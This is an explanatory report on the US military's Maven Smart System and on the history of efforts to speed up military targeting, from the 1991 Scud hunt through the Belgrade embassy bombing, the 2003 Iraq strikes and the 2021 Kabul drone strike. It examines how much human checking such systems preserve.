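# The Maven Smart System and the US Army's experiments in faster targeting

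## What Maven is and how the US military chooses targets

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that US military staff use to view intelligence on one map, review possible targets, assign weapons to them and check the results of strikes. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds it. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply artificial intelligence (AI) to military intelligence, starting with drone video. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use MSS. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function such as transport.

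Officials and journalists often use "Maven" for both the program and the platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two. Maven is the program, and its several lines of work include software that recognizes objects in imagery. MSS is the platform, which displays Maven's detections along with many other data feeds. When a drone films a truck, a Maven model marks the truck as a possible military vehicle, and MSS shows the mark on a map beside radar tracks, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

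### From drone video to a program of record

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017 under the name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Its first job was to label drone imagery, according to a Reuters report on Newsmax. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the military had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video, and according to CSIS some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Software that could flag a vehicle or a person would let analysts skip footage that showed neither.

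Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has remained the main contractor. The program's place inside the Pentagon has been less stable. CSIS says it began in the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security, while Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* describes a plan to move it to that office from Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm, as Work had first proposed.

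In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took the geospatial part, including the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, paid for the MSS licenses and ran the text-based functions. The handover was slow, and in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for the delay, according to *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). NGA became responsible for its part in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

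In a memo of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, directed that MSS become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, and that its oversight pass from NGA to the CDAO within 30 days. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. Feinberg also wanted a study of whether MSS should eventually move to an office of that name. Palantir says NGA's part of Maven had already become a program of record in 2023, so the term can refer to either designation.

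Becoming a program of record affects training and maintenance as well as funding. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not start organizing either in earnest until a system has that status, and that MSS had lacked formal training for that reason. She also thought that MSS had spread so fast because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it.

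Public reporting does not show whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had set almost two dozen tasks, including moving all MSS contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir, and he let the research and engineering office adjust the timetable if a task threatened to disrupt delivery to the forces, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the transition as ordered by Feinberg rather than completed. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and its existing programs were to continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

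Oversight of MSS seems to have moved to the renamed office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) placed MSS under that office in late November but did not report that the wider transition was complete. Feinberg had promised in March that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability," but Pentagon spokespersons would not say who directed the MSS program, and an anonymous source said that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer did.

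NGA still has its own Maven program. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, described it to a House subcommittee sixteen days after Feinberg's memo as a cloud platform for automatic object detection, data analysis and visualization that feeds more than 40 tools in the services and combatant commands. Feinberg moved the administration and oversight of MSS. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, read the memo as changing nothing, in theory, for NGA's program, though she told DefenseScoop that she meant to check. On that reading, one agency runs much of the software that finds objects in imagery, and another office runs the platform that staff use to act on them.

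### Contracts and users

The Pentagon signed its first dedicated MSS contract with Palantir in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years, and in May 2025 raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A ceiling is the most the government may order, not what it has spent. In the week of the increase, the Army bought $795 million in new MSS licenses, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). That purchase and the original $480 million add up to $1.275 billion, so the $795 million is probably already counted in the new ceiling. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform.

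User numbers need more care, because officials have counted different things under one name.

| Date | Users | What the official counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 20,000 active | "NGA Maven" | Breaking Defense |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | "Maven" | Harper |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 active | "NGA Maven" | Markham |
| September 2026 | over 100,000 | "Maven" | Harper |

The March figure is lower than the January one, which makes sense only if the two officials were counting different groups. NGA's count rose by about half in ten months, while the Pentagon's doubled in eight. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary who gave the later Pentagon count, linked the growth to the war with Iran, which began between the two Pentagon counts. CSIS estimated that MSS had roughly 80,000 users by treating the May 2025 figure of 20,000 as MSS users and applying Palantir's claim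 that the user base doubles every six months. The estimate is plausible given the later counts, but the 20,000 may have been users of the other product.

Users also do not necessarily work on targets. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, and a service-wide license has given all its commands access to MSS since 1 October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon is also extending MSS to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. The published totals give no breakdown, so a hundred thousand users could include a fairly small number who review targets.

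### How the military chooses a target

The US military's procedure for choosing targets is older than Maven and applies with or without it. Joint Publication 3-60, the military's targeting manual, sets out a cycle of six phases. The commander states what the operation should achieve. Staff identify and rank people, places or equipment whose loss would help achieve it. Specialists work out which weapons would have the desired effect and what harm they might do to civilians. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces. The units plan and carry out their missions. Analysts then assess the results, which feed into the next cycle.

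Suppose an enemy keeps a truck-mounted missile launcher in a shelter at a known base. An analyst nominates the shelter as a target and supplies a file of images and other intelligence. Other analysts, some at agencies outside the command, vet the file by checking that the building is a launcher shelter and that the coordinates are right. The commander's staff, advised by a military lawyer, validate the target by asking whether US forces may lawfully attack it, whether the rules of engagement allow it and whether the attack would serve the commander's aims. They also check it against the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves the attack. If the staff expect more than a set level of civilian harm, the decision goes to a more senior officer.

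All this can take days or weeks. The military calls it deliberate targeting, and it suits things that stay where they are.

Now suppose the launcher leaves its shelter and drives off. The plan for the shelter is useless, and the crew may fire within the hour. Dynamic targeting is the procedure for targets that staff discover too late for the planned cycle, or that change after entering it. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, one version of what soldiers call the kill chain. In the find step, a person or program notices a long vehicle on a forest road in images from a drone. To fix it, analysts establish exactly where it is and whether it is a launcher or a timber truck. To track it, they keep a sensor on it while it moves. In the target step, staff choose a weapon, check for civilians and restrictions, and obtain approval. An aircraft or artillery battery then engages,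 and someone studies the imagery afterwards to assess whether the launcher is out of action.

Even when time is short, somebody has to establish that the vehicle is a launcher and that attacking it is lawful. In deliberate targeting, these questions can go to separate offices, which may send a file back and wait for better pictures. In dynamic targeting, a small cell in one room may have to answer them in minutes, partly at the same time, and often from the same few images.

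Maven's recognition software is used mainly in the find and fix steps, and MSS handles the rest. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a detected object, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. CSIS's term "human validation" can mislead, because it means confirming that the software has labeled an object correctly, which is much closer to vetting than to target validation. A person could correctly confirm the label "launcher" without judging whether an attack would be lawful or useful.

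Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

### Three meanings of "targets per hour"

Claims about Maven's speed often give a number of targets in a given time. In a hypothetical hour, software marks 500 objects in imagery, and staff or the software itself nominate 60 of them for attack. Officers accept 20, reject 30 and leave ten for later. Aircraft and artillery hit six. A spokesperson could honestly report the 60 nominations, the 50 decisions to accept or reject, or the six strikes as the number of targets the cell handled. Officials also cite detections, which may lead to nominations. Markham told Congress that NGA's program "produces millions of detections."

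The published figures count different things. When Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described the Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour, he spoke of "choosing and dismissing targets," so rejected nominations would count toward the total. CSIS reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of the same war, or about 14 an hour. These rates neither contradict the Army's goal nor show that anyone reached it. Neither strike figure comes with the number of nominations that officers rejected, and without that number, a count of strikes is little evidence of how closely people checked.

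Officials also give times for a single target. Whitworth said that in an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Markham's figure, a reduction of as much as 80 percent in some cases, covers only the time to detect an object of interest. Neither figure converts directly into targets per hour, because the slowest step limits the overall rate. If software finds launchers ten times as fast but the cell's only lawyer still needs six minutes for each one, the cell can validate no more than ten an hour.

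## Attempts to speed up targeting before AI, 1991 to 2021

### The hunt for Scud launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the slowest step was finding the target. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck-mounted launchers, which could drive to a firing point, shoot and leave. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, initially called the Scud "militarily insignificant," and commanders did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the air campaign. But the missiles mattered politically because Israeli retaliation could have started a much wider war, and the United States had to persuade Israel not to strike back, according to the magazine's *The Iraqi File*.

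Iraqi crews hid their Scud launchers under camouflage, often moved them at night and drove quickly to a new hiding place after firing. They also set out convincing decoys, according to SOF News' *Desert Storm*. The best measure of how well this worked is in the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official study of the air campaign. In an extract from its 1993 summary published by PBS, Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen count 42 occasions when crews of patrolling strike aircraft saw a Scud launch. In only eight could the crew find the target well enough to drop a weapon. The aircraft's sensors could rarely pick out a launcher, even when the crew knew roughly where it had fired from. A faster approval procedure would not have helped in the other 34 cases, because commanders had no target to approve.

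Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers, but the Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites the survey's finding that most, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. The hunt ended without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher from the air. The usual explanation, given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), is that the Iraqis could shoot and drive off faster than anyone could locate them. But some crews reached and attacked objects they had mistaken for launchers, and arriving sooner would not have helped them identify those objects.

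### Kosovo and the Chinese embassy

During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, more than a dozen governments voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The allies chose this process because each government wanted a say in what the alliance bombed, and better sensors would not have sped it up.

In the Kosovo war, the air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs air missions, set up a Flex-Targeting Cell to help aircrews piece together information on mobile targets such as Serb tanks. According to *Decision Making Inside the Loop*, by the Air Force officer Michael Kometer, the center tightened the rules on when crews could attack after NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed a civilian convoy near Djakovica. Crews then called for permission in most cases, probably more often than the rules required, and the cell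 concentrated so much on enforcing the rules that it slowed the attacks it was supposed to speed up. Near the end of the war, a Kosovo Liberation Army offensive drew Serb troops into the open, and the center delegated more decisions.

Kometer explains the change by saying that commanders at first thought no single strike on a tank was worth risking a bombing error that might split the alliance, but accepted more risk once they had a chance of defeating the Serb army. They loosened and tightened the procedure during the short war with largely the same equipment.

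The war's best-known targeting error occurred on 7 May 1999, when US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the military. The target was not mobile, and the decision was not hurried. Intelligence officers had begun considering the headquarters in March, so they and the later reviewers had about two months.

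George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a House committee in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The agency had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for the bomb. In mid-April an officer tried to find the building on three maps, none of which showed either the directorate or the embassy's current site. The officer then used intersection and resection, land-navigation techniques that give soldiers only the approximate position of a distant point, and picked a building about 300 meters from the real headquarters.

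The CIA then reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had determined the location. The file went to European Command and the Joint Staff without a warning, and reviewers there assumed that the coordinates were right. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, which Tenet called a circular process. They also searched for protected buildings nearby, but every database that listed the embassy still gave its old address, some four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had since visited the new building.

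Some government employees knew where the embassy was, but the reviewers never asked them. The State Department also admitted this in its account to China, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (posted in 2015).

One intelligence officer came across the nomination by chance and doubted it, because he remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples that was handling the target, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He then left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He reached another officer in Naples, but the aircraft were already on their way. The people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

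Tenet refused to blame time pressure, and the sequence of events supports him. The review had several stages, but each relied on the same coordinates and the same outdated databases, so another week of review would probably have changed nothing. A five-minute telephone call to someone who had been to the embassy might have caught the error. The case was also unusual because this was the only target the CIA selected for the NATO campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tenet admitted that the agency had no guidelines for selecting targets. Afterwards the intelligence agencies set up rapid updates for critical database entries and began reporting when embassies moved. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, promised new targeting procedures.

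### Live video over Afghanistan

About a year after Kosovo, General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, challenged the service to hit emerging targets in "single-digit minutes." Some of the existing delay was easy to give up because nobody had intended it as a safeguard. Maj. Gen. Daniel Leaf, who had commanded a fighter wing in the Kosovo war, described two training flights to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On one, British Harrier pilots followed spoken directions ("Do you see this bridge or this building?") and took about ten minutes to find the target. On the other, F-16 pilots received the target's location and description over a basic data link, then found and attacked it in less than a minute. The flights used different aircraft and were not a controlled comparison.

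The war in Afghanistan, which began in October 2001, brought two more changes. Crews of AC-130 gunships began receiving live video from Predator drones, which analysts at an operations center or in the United States would previously have filtered first. The crews could now study the area on the way and start firing without preparatory passes. The military also armed Predators with Hellfire missiles, so that the aircraft watching a target could attack it. This removed the wait for a strike aircraft to arrive, which better communications could not shorten. Leaf pointed out that no data link will get a bomb to a target in nine minutes if the airplane is 20 minutes away.

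Live video also brought distant commanders into the decision. On the second night of the war, a CIA Predator found a convoy that seemed to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, watched from Tampa, Florida. At the air operations center in Saudi Arabia, Brig. Gen. David Deptula and Lt. Gen. Charles Wald had F-18 fighters 20 miles south of the convoy and were trying to reach Franks for permission to attack. While they were on the phone, they saw a vehicle blow up on the screen. Franks had ordered the Predator to fire. The survivors drove to another building, where the risk of civilian harm was high enough that Franks called Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

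The accounts of that night conflict. Franks wrote that he had asked the operations center to arrange an attack while the convoy was in the open, but that the center could not do so fast enough. The center apparently never received the request. Franks also insisted that his lawyer had agreed to each target, while insiders told the journalist Seymour Hersh that Central Command's lawyers had balked at the second building. According to Kometer, none of the people watching knew the whole situation, and the man who could give permission did not directly control the fighters. Col. Jeffrey Hodgdon, who ran the center's cell for such targets, told Kometer that getting permission from Central Command was the cell's biggest problem throughout.

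Rumsfeld and the National Security Council had set strict rules for targets where civilians might die, which deliberately included a check at a high level. The failure of two generals to reach a third by telephone was an unplanned obstacle. Some strikes were still quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes one by a B-52 bomber that took 19 minutes, although most targeting took far longer, for technical, procedural and political reasons.

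### The targeting cell of 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the Air Force held three exercises in hunting Scuds and handling targets that appeared during operations, and its staff wrote down formal procedures for the first time. The result was the time-sensitive targeting cell at the air operations center in Saudi Arabia. In the official statistics, "time-sensitive" targets included only leaders, terrorists, and weapons of mass destruction along with the missiles that might carry them. The cell also handled "dynamic" targets, which were mostly other things that moved, and helped with many ordinary missions.

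The 2003 cell had 25 soldiers, sailors, airmen, Marines and allied troops, according to Orban's Air Force public affairs article, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. They worked inside a much larger headquarters, which Heinloo's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* puts at about 672 airmen. Army officials later claimed that 20 people using Maven had matched the cell, but the comparison depends on whether one also counts the headquarters staff around it.

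A report of a target might come by telephone from the United States or by radio from a pilot who had spotted something. The team first had to confirm what it was, moving a drone or another sensor to look again if necessary. Lt. Col. Gary Backes, one of its coordinators, showed Orban how this worked with a mobile radar truck on the southern edge of Baghdad. His computer displayed maps and satellite photographs, the aircraft in the air and the weapons available. The software, the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, gathered this information in one place for the people who made the choice.

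The team also estimated the harm to civilians using computer models of how a weapon's blast and fragments would spread, then looked for a smaller weapon or a different angle of attack. If the estimate was high, the report went up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the secretary of defense (Stutz, 2003, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*). Once the right officer had approved the strike, the cell's operations director contacted the forces that would carry it out.

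Franks had also drawn up a table of who could approve each class of target and how much verification it required. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft could often direct attacks on Scuds in Iraq's western desert themselves, but decisions to attack leaders stayed near the top of the chain of command. Finding someone with authority to approve a strike had taken so much time in Afghanistan, and the table shortened that search by settling who had authority before a target appeared.

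In the first 21 days the cell worked on more than 3,500 targets and directed more than 2,100 attacks, or about 100 a day, according to Kometer. The other 1,400 or so targets could include some that the team rejected, some that drove off and some for which no aircraft was free. Only 842 of the attacks were on targets officially classed as time-sensitive (156) or dynamic (686). Air Force Magazine (2003) reported that the coalition made some 20,000 strikes in all, so the cell directed roughly a tenth of them. Kometer thought the cell would have joined in more missions with more sensors or more capacity to coordinate them. The official report that gave the figure of 842 included no assessment of the bombs' accuracy, according to Government Executive's *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

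Coordinating one mission took from minutes to hours. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, estimated that hitting a time-sensitive target usually took about an hour. The table lists this unofficial estimate alongside the other published times.

| Case | Time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | 14 days on average | Approval only | *Compressing the Kill Chain* |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | 19 minutes | One B-52 strike | *From Sensor to Shooter* |
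| Iraq, first strike on Saddam Hussein | 6.5 hours | Tip to bombs, including the president's decision | Kometer |
| Iraq, 7 April 2003 strike on Saddam Hussein | 45 minutes | Tip to bombs, with the bomber already in the air | Kometer |
| Iraq, time-sensitive targets in general | 20 minutes to about an hour | Sighting to strike | StrategyPage |
| Iraq, help for special forces | 2 to 3 minutes | Call for help to support | Orban |

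These figures do not form a trend. The Kosovo average covers a single step, and most of the others describe cases that people reported because they were fast. The special forces in the last row had presumably already found the enemy when they asked for help, so most of the work of finding and identifying a target was done.

The two strikes on Saddam Hussein are the closest to a fair comparison, but they differed in almost everything that affects how long a strike takes. For the first, President Bush and his advisers had to decide whether to change the plan for the whole war, and the aircraft were still on the ground. For the second, the decision went no higher than Franks, and a B-1 bomber was about twelve minutes away. Most of the hours saved probably came from the shorter chain of approval and the aircraft already in position, and few from the cell's software.

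Better information can also shorten a deliberate check without removing it. *From Sensor to Shooter* argues that politicians are more willing to approve a strike when they have stronger confirmation of what the target is. Rules written in advance help in a similar way. Maj. Gen. Stanley McChrystal, then vice director for operations on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that even the fastest strikes had a legal review and met criteria that planners had worked out beforehand. Those criteria could establish that Saddam Hussein was a lawful target, but not whether he was in a particular house.

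### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

US forces made 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion, and none killed the intended person, according to *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target*. The organization's researchers visited the sites of four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians and injured dozens more. Total civilian casualties from all 50 strikes may be much higher.

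The strike of 7 April was one of the four. US intelligence had reportedly picked up a call on a Thuraya satellite phone that seemed to place Saddam Hussein in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad, and a human source reportedly confirmed it. Forty-five minutes later, four 2,000-pound bombs hit a house there. About 18 civilians died. Officials praised the operation's speed, although McChrystal conceded that the Pentagon did not know who had been inside.

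The phone's location was far less precise than the bombs. According to the manufacturer, a Thuraya phone's position was accurate to within 100 meters. The bombs had a circular error probable of 13 meters, which means that half of them should land within 13 meters of the aim point. The area that might contain the caller was about 59 times as large as the area where half the bombs should land. It was also unclear how the military knew who was holding the phone.

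A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that staff had not properly estimated the civilian harm at al-Mansur because they had too little time, and that the same was true of other leadership strikes. This contradicts the public account of the cell, in which a sergeant told Stutz, "We leave nothing to chance." But more time would have helped only if someone had used it to find better evidence. The first strike on Saddam Hussein took six and a half hours, but it hit a farm where he was not present, and the bunker it targeted did not exist.

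Haste was most dangerous where identification was weak and the bombs fell among homes. In the rest of the campaign, Human Rights Watch found that the harm estimates had worked well for most targets planned in advance. Outside cluster-bomb attacks, it found no civilian deaths directly linked to air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field, even though many of those were also emerging targets. A tank in the desert is easier to recognize than a man in a house, and there are usually fewer civilians nearby.

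Fifty failed air strikes on Iraq should have prompted someone to stop. Human Rights Watch blamed the assessment of strike results, which a senior Central Command official called "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. Dawn's *US air strikes on Iraq failed says paper* reports that officials told reporters after the invasion that the strikes had raised questions about Iraqi deception.

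Speeding up strikes also meant dividing the work among more people. In *Command in Air War* (2005), the thesis behind his study, Kometer notes that aircrews had once done everything from finding a target to hitting it, but now often did only the last part. He warned that this could make accidents more likely, because people who drift from procedure in quiet periods may no longer work well together when the pace rises. The crew that bombed al-Mansur could hit the right coordinates, but it relied on others for the claim that Saddam Hussein was there.

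### Raids that fed later raids

Later in 2003, McChrystal took over the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secretive raiding units. In Iraq his task force hunted insurgent networks, above all al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose members hid among civilians. The task force often knew them only by a nickname or a telephone number. It developed a method with six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate.

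Suppose an informer names a man who builds car bombs. Analysts find him by linking his name to a phone, and a drone follows his car until they can fix him at a particular house. That night a team finishes the operation by raiding the house and capturing or killing him. The team then exploits the site by collecting phones and papers and questioning the people inside. Analysts discover that one phone called the same number every evening, and they disseminate that number to the other units. The next raid begins with finding the person who uses it.

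Older versions of the kill chain put most of the effort into reaching the target. For the task force, a raid was also a way to collect intelligence, and the longest delay came after it. Early in the war, seized papers and phones could sit in bags until a translator or an analyst at another agency was available. The task force brought analysts and interrogators to its own base and shared results with other agencies every day. Much of the time this saved had been spent waiting, and the wait had not been introduced to protect civilians. By McChrystal's own later count, the task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later.

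Unlike a bomber crew over Baghdad, a raiding team could also see whom it had found. But the cycle could carry errors from one raid to the next. If the number in the phone belonged to the bomb-maker's cousin, the next team might raid the cousin's home, and that raid would still count toward the monthly total.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US evacuation from Kabul, an American drone crew fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the US had intelligence that another attack might follow, possibly using a similar car. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

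The military had followed the car for about eight hours. Analysts watched Ahmadi visit a place they associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch and load containers they thought held explosives, but which probably held water. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

In November, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported that his investigation had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. Once the strike team had connected the Corolla with the expected attack, its members interpreted an ordinary working day as preparation for a bombing.

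Said also took into account the pressure on the team. Before a planned strike, analysts may spend days learning a person's routine and who lives around him. This team believed an attack on the airport was imminent and that they had to act before the car got there. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch, but Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

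He recommended a review of how strike cells check for civilians before firing, and procedures to counter confirmation bias, including assigning someone in the cell to challenge its conclusions. Eight hours would have left plenty of time for such a challenge.

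## How a target moves through the Maven Smart System, from demonstrations and documents

The targeting cell of 2003 already had maps, aircraft and weapons on one display, but reports of new targets reached it by telephone or radio. In MSS, a target can first appear on the same map that staff later use to choose a weapon. Most public knowledge of how this works comes from Pentagon and Palantir demonstrations and from CSIS, whose researchers also read unpublished Palantir documents. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds the observations of outside researchers who attended a development exercise in June 2023. Probasco left out technical details because the military was still using the system.

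At a Palantir event in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated how staff could use MSS to aim weapons at targets in the Middle East. "When we started this, it literally took hours to do what you just saw," he told the audience, according to the Reuters report on Newsmax. Unlike staff in a war, a presenter picks the example in advance and has no other targets waiting.

### From an image to a target

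Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a truck carrying an air-defense radar, parked beside some warehouses. The photograph enters MSS along with Central Command's other feeds. Industry sources told CSIS that there are now significantly more of these feeds than the 179 the journalist Katrina Manson reported for 2024. According to Probasco, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air support have no easy access to satellite imagery without MSS.

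People decide which feeds to connect. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that during the Iran war his office added new sources of signals intelligence (drawn from intercepted communications and other emissions) and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. But MSS limits what each user sees according to role and security clearance. An analyst with access to an intercepted radar signal might know that the truck's radar is on, while a colleague looking at the same spot sees only the photograph. CSIS does not explain whether the colleague can tell that some data is missing.

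A computer-vision model searches the photograph and draws a yellow box around the truck. Friendly forces and no-strike zones have blue outlines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Users can choose which models to run, which gives them some influence over what the software looks for.

An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures, so nobody will ever look at most of the pictures in which the software finds nothing. An analyst may notice if the model labels a timber truck as a radar, but probably nobody will notice a radar that it misses.

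The blue outlines also depend on earlier human work. The software could outline a clinic behind the warehouses as a no-strike zone only if someone had entered the clinic's current address in a database. Nobody had entered the current address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Next, an analyst opens the image and confirms or rejects the label. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward." The analyst can compare the image with other sources on the same map, which might include a radar signal from the same place. But CSIS does not report how long analysts take, how often they reject a label, or whether they must consult a second source before confirming one. Readers can't learn this from a demonstration either, because it shows one person confirming a label that the presenter already knows is correct.

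Some intelligence may also reach commanders without this check. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, the former NGA director, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending out intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated," with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it, according to a copy of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews. He wanted to use it "for everything, not just targeting." This is a third-hand report of a plan that NGA may not have carried out, and analysts at a command could still check the intelligence when it arrived.

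Once an analyst has confirmed the label, someone has to decide whether to make the truck a target. Palantir lists "target management" among the platform's functions. Probasco describes exercises in which participants identify and locate possible targets, rule out any unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to units. In CSIS's account of the demonstrations, however, the user goes straight from a detected object to a choice of weapons.

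A short demonstration can leave out the lawyer's review and the estimate of civilian harm without implying that real units skip them. But it is unclear whether MSS stops a user from continuing until someone has made those checks, or only provides a place to record them. A missed check could kill people working in the warehouses.

### From a target to a strike

Once staff accept the truck as a target, MSS helps them choose a weapon. A feature called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes aircraft or other platforms and the munitions they should use, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS says users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

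If a rocket battery could hit the truck in three minutes, an armed drone in six and a fighter jet low on fuel in ten, a ranking by time would put the battery first. An officer might still prefer the drone, because its missile is smaller and its camera would show if a worker walked up to the truck. CSIS does not mention civilian harm among the points of comparison. The software may account for it elsewhere, but if it does not, the officer has to consider it.

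MSS then sends the request up the chain of command for approval. CSIS writes that "the user can order the strike," which blurs the difference between the staff officer who prepares a request and the commander who has the authority to approve it. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That would be true whether the commander opens the satellite image, asks about the warehouses and sends the request back, or just reads a line of text and presses a button. CSIS does not describe what the approving officer sees or how often officers reject requests.

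A unit then fires. The crew still has to prepare the weapon, and the weapon has to reach the truck. Probasco reports that the Scarlet Dragon exercises end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

After a strike, the user can watch the site through a drone or another sensor. Analysts study the damage and can store their assessments in MSS. This could speed up strike assessment, which was too slow in 2003, because analysts should spend less time looking for imagery and target files when both are in one place. But someone still has to find a sensor with a view of the site, and studying the pictures takes time. A burned-out truck would show that the weapon hit, but might not show whether the truck had carried a radar.

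### The time MSS saves

Stanley told the March audience that the same work had once taken "about eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right." In May he told Congress of analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens," and in September Defense One reported the number as "six, eight, ten" systems. These are rough recollections, and the real number probably varied between headquarters. Some of the older systems were not connected to a common screen, and analysts might have had to consult printouts from terminals in different places, according to CSIS.

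MSS removes much of this fetching and copying. It also shortens the search for an available weapon and puts the request for permission into the same software. People sometimes mistype coordinates when copying them between systems, so fewer transfers should mean fewer such mistakes, although a shared map does not correct coordinates that were wrong to begin with.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was surely speaking loosely, but his figures illustrate how targeting could become much faster without analysts giving the evidence less attention. At that ratio, an analyst might spend 97 minutes assembling the evidence on a truck and three minutes studying it. If software assembled the evidence instantly, the analyst could still study it for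 three minutes and finish about 33 times as fast.

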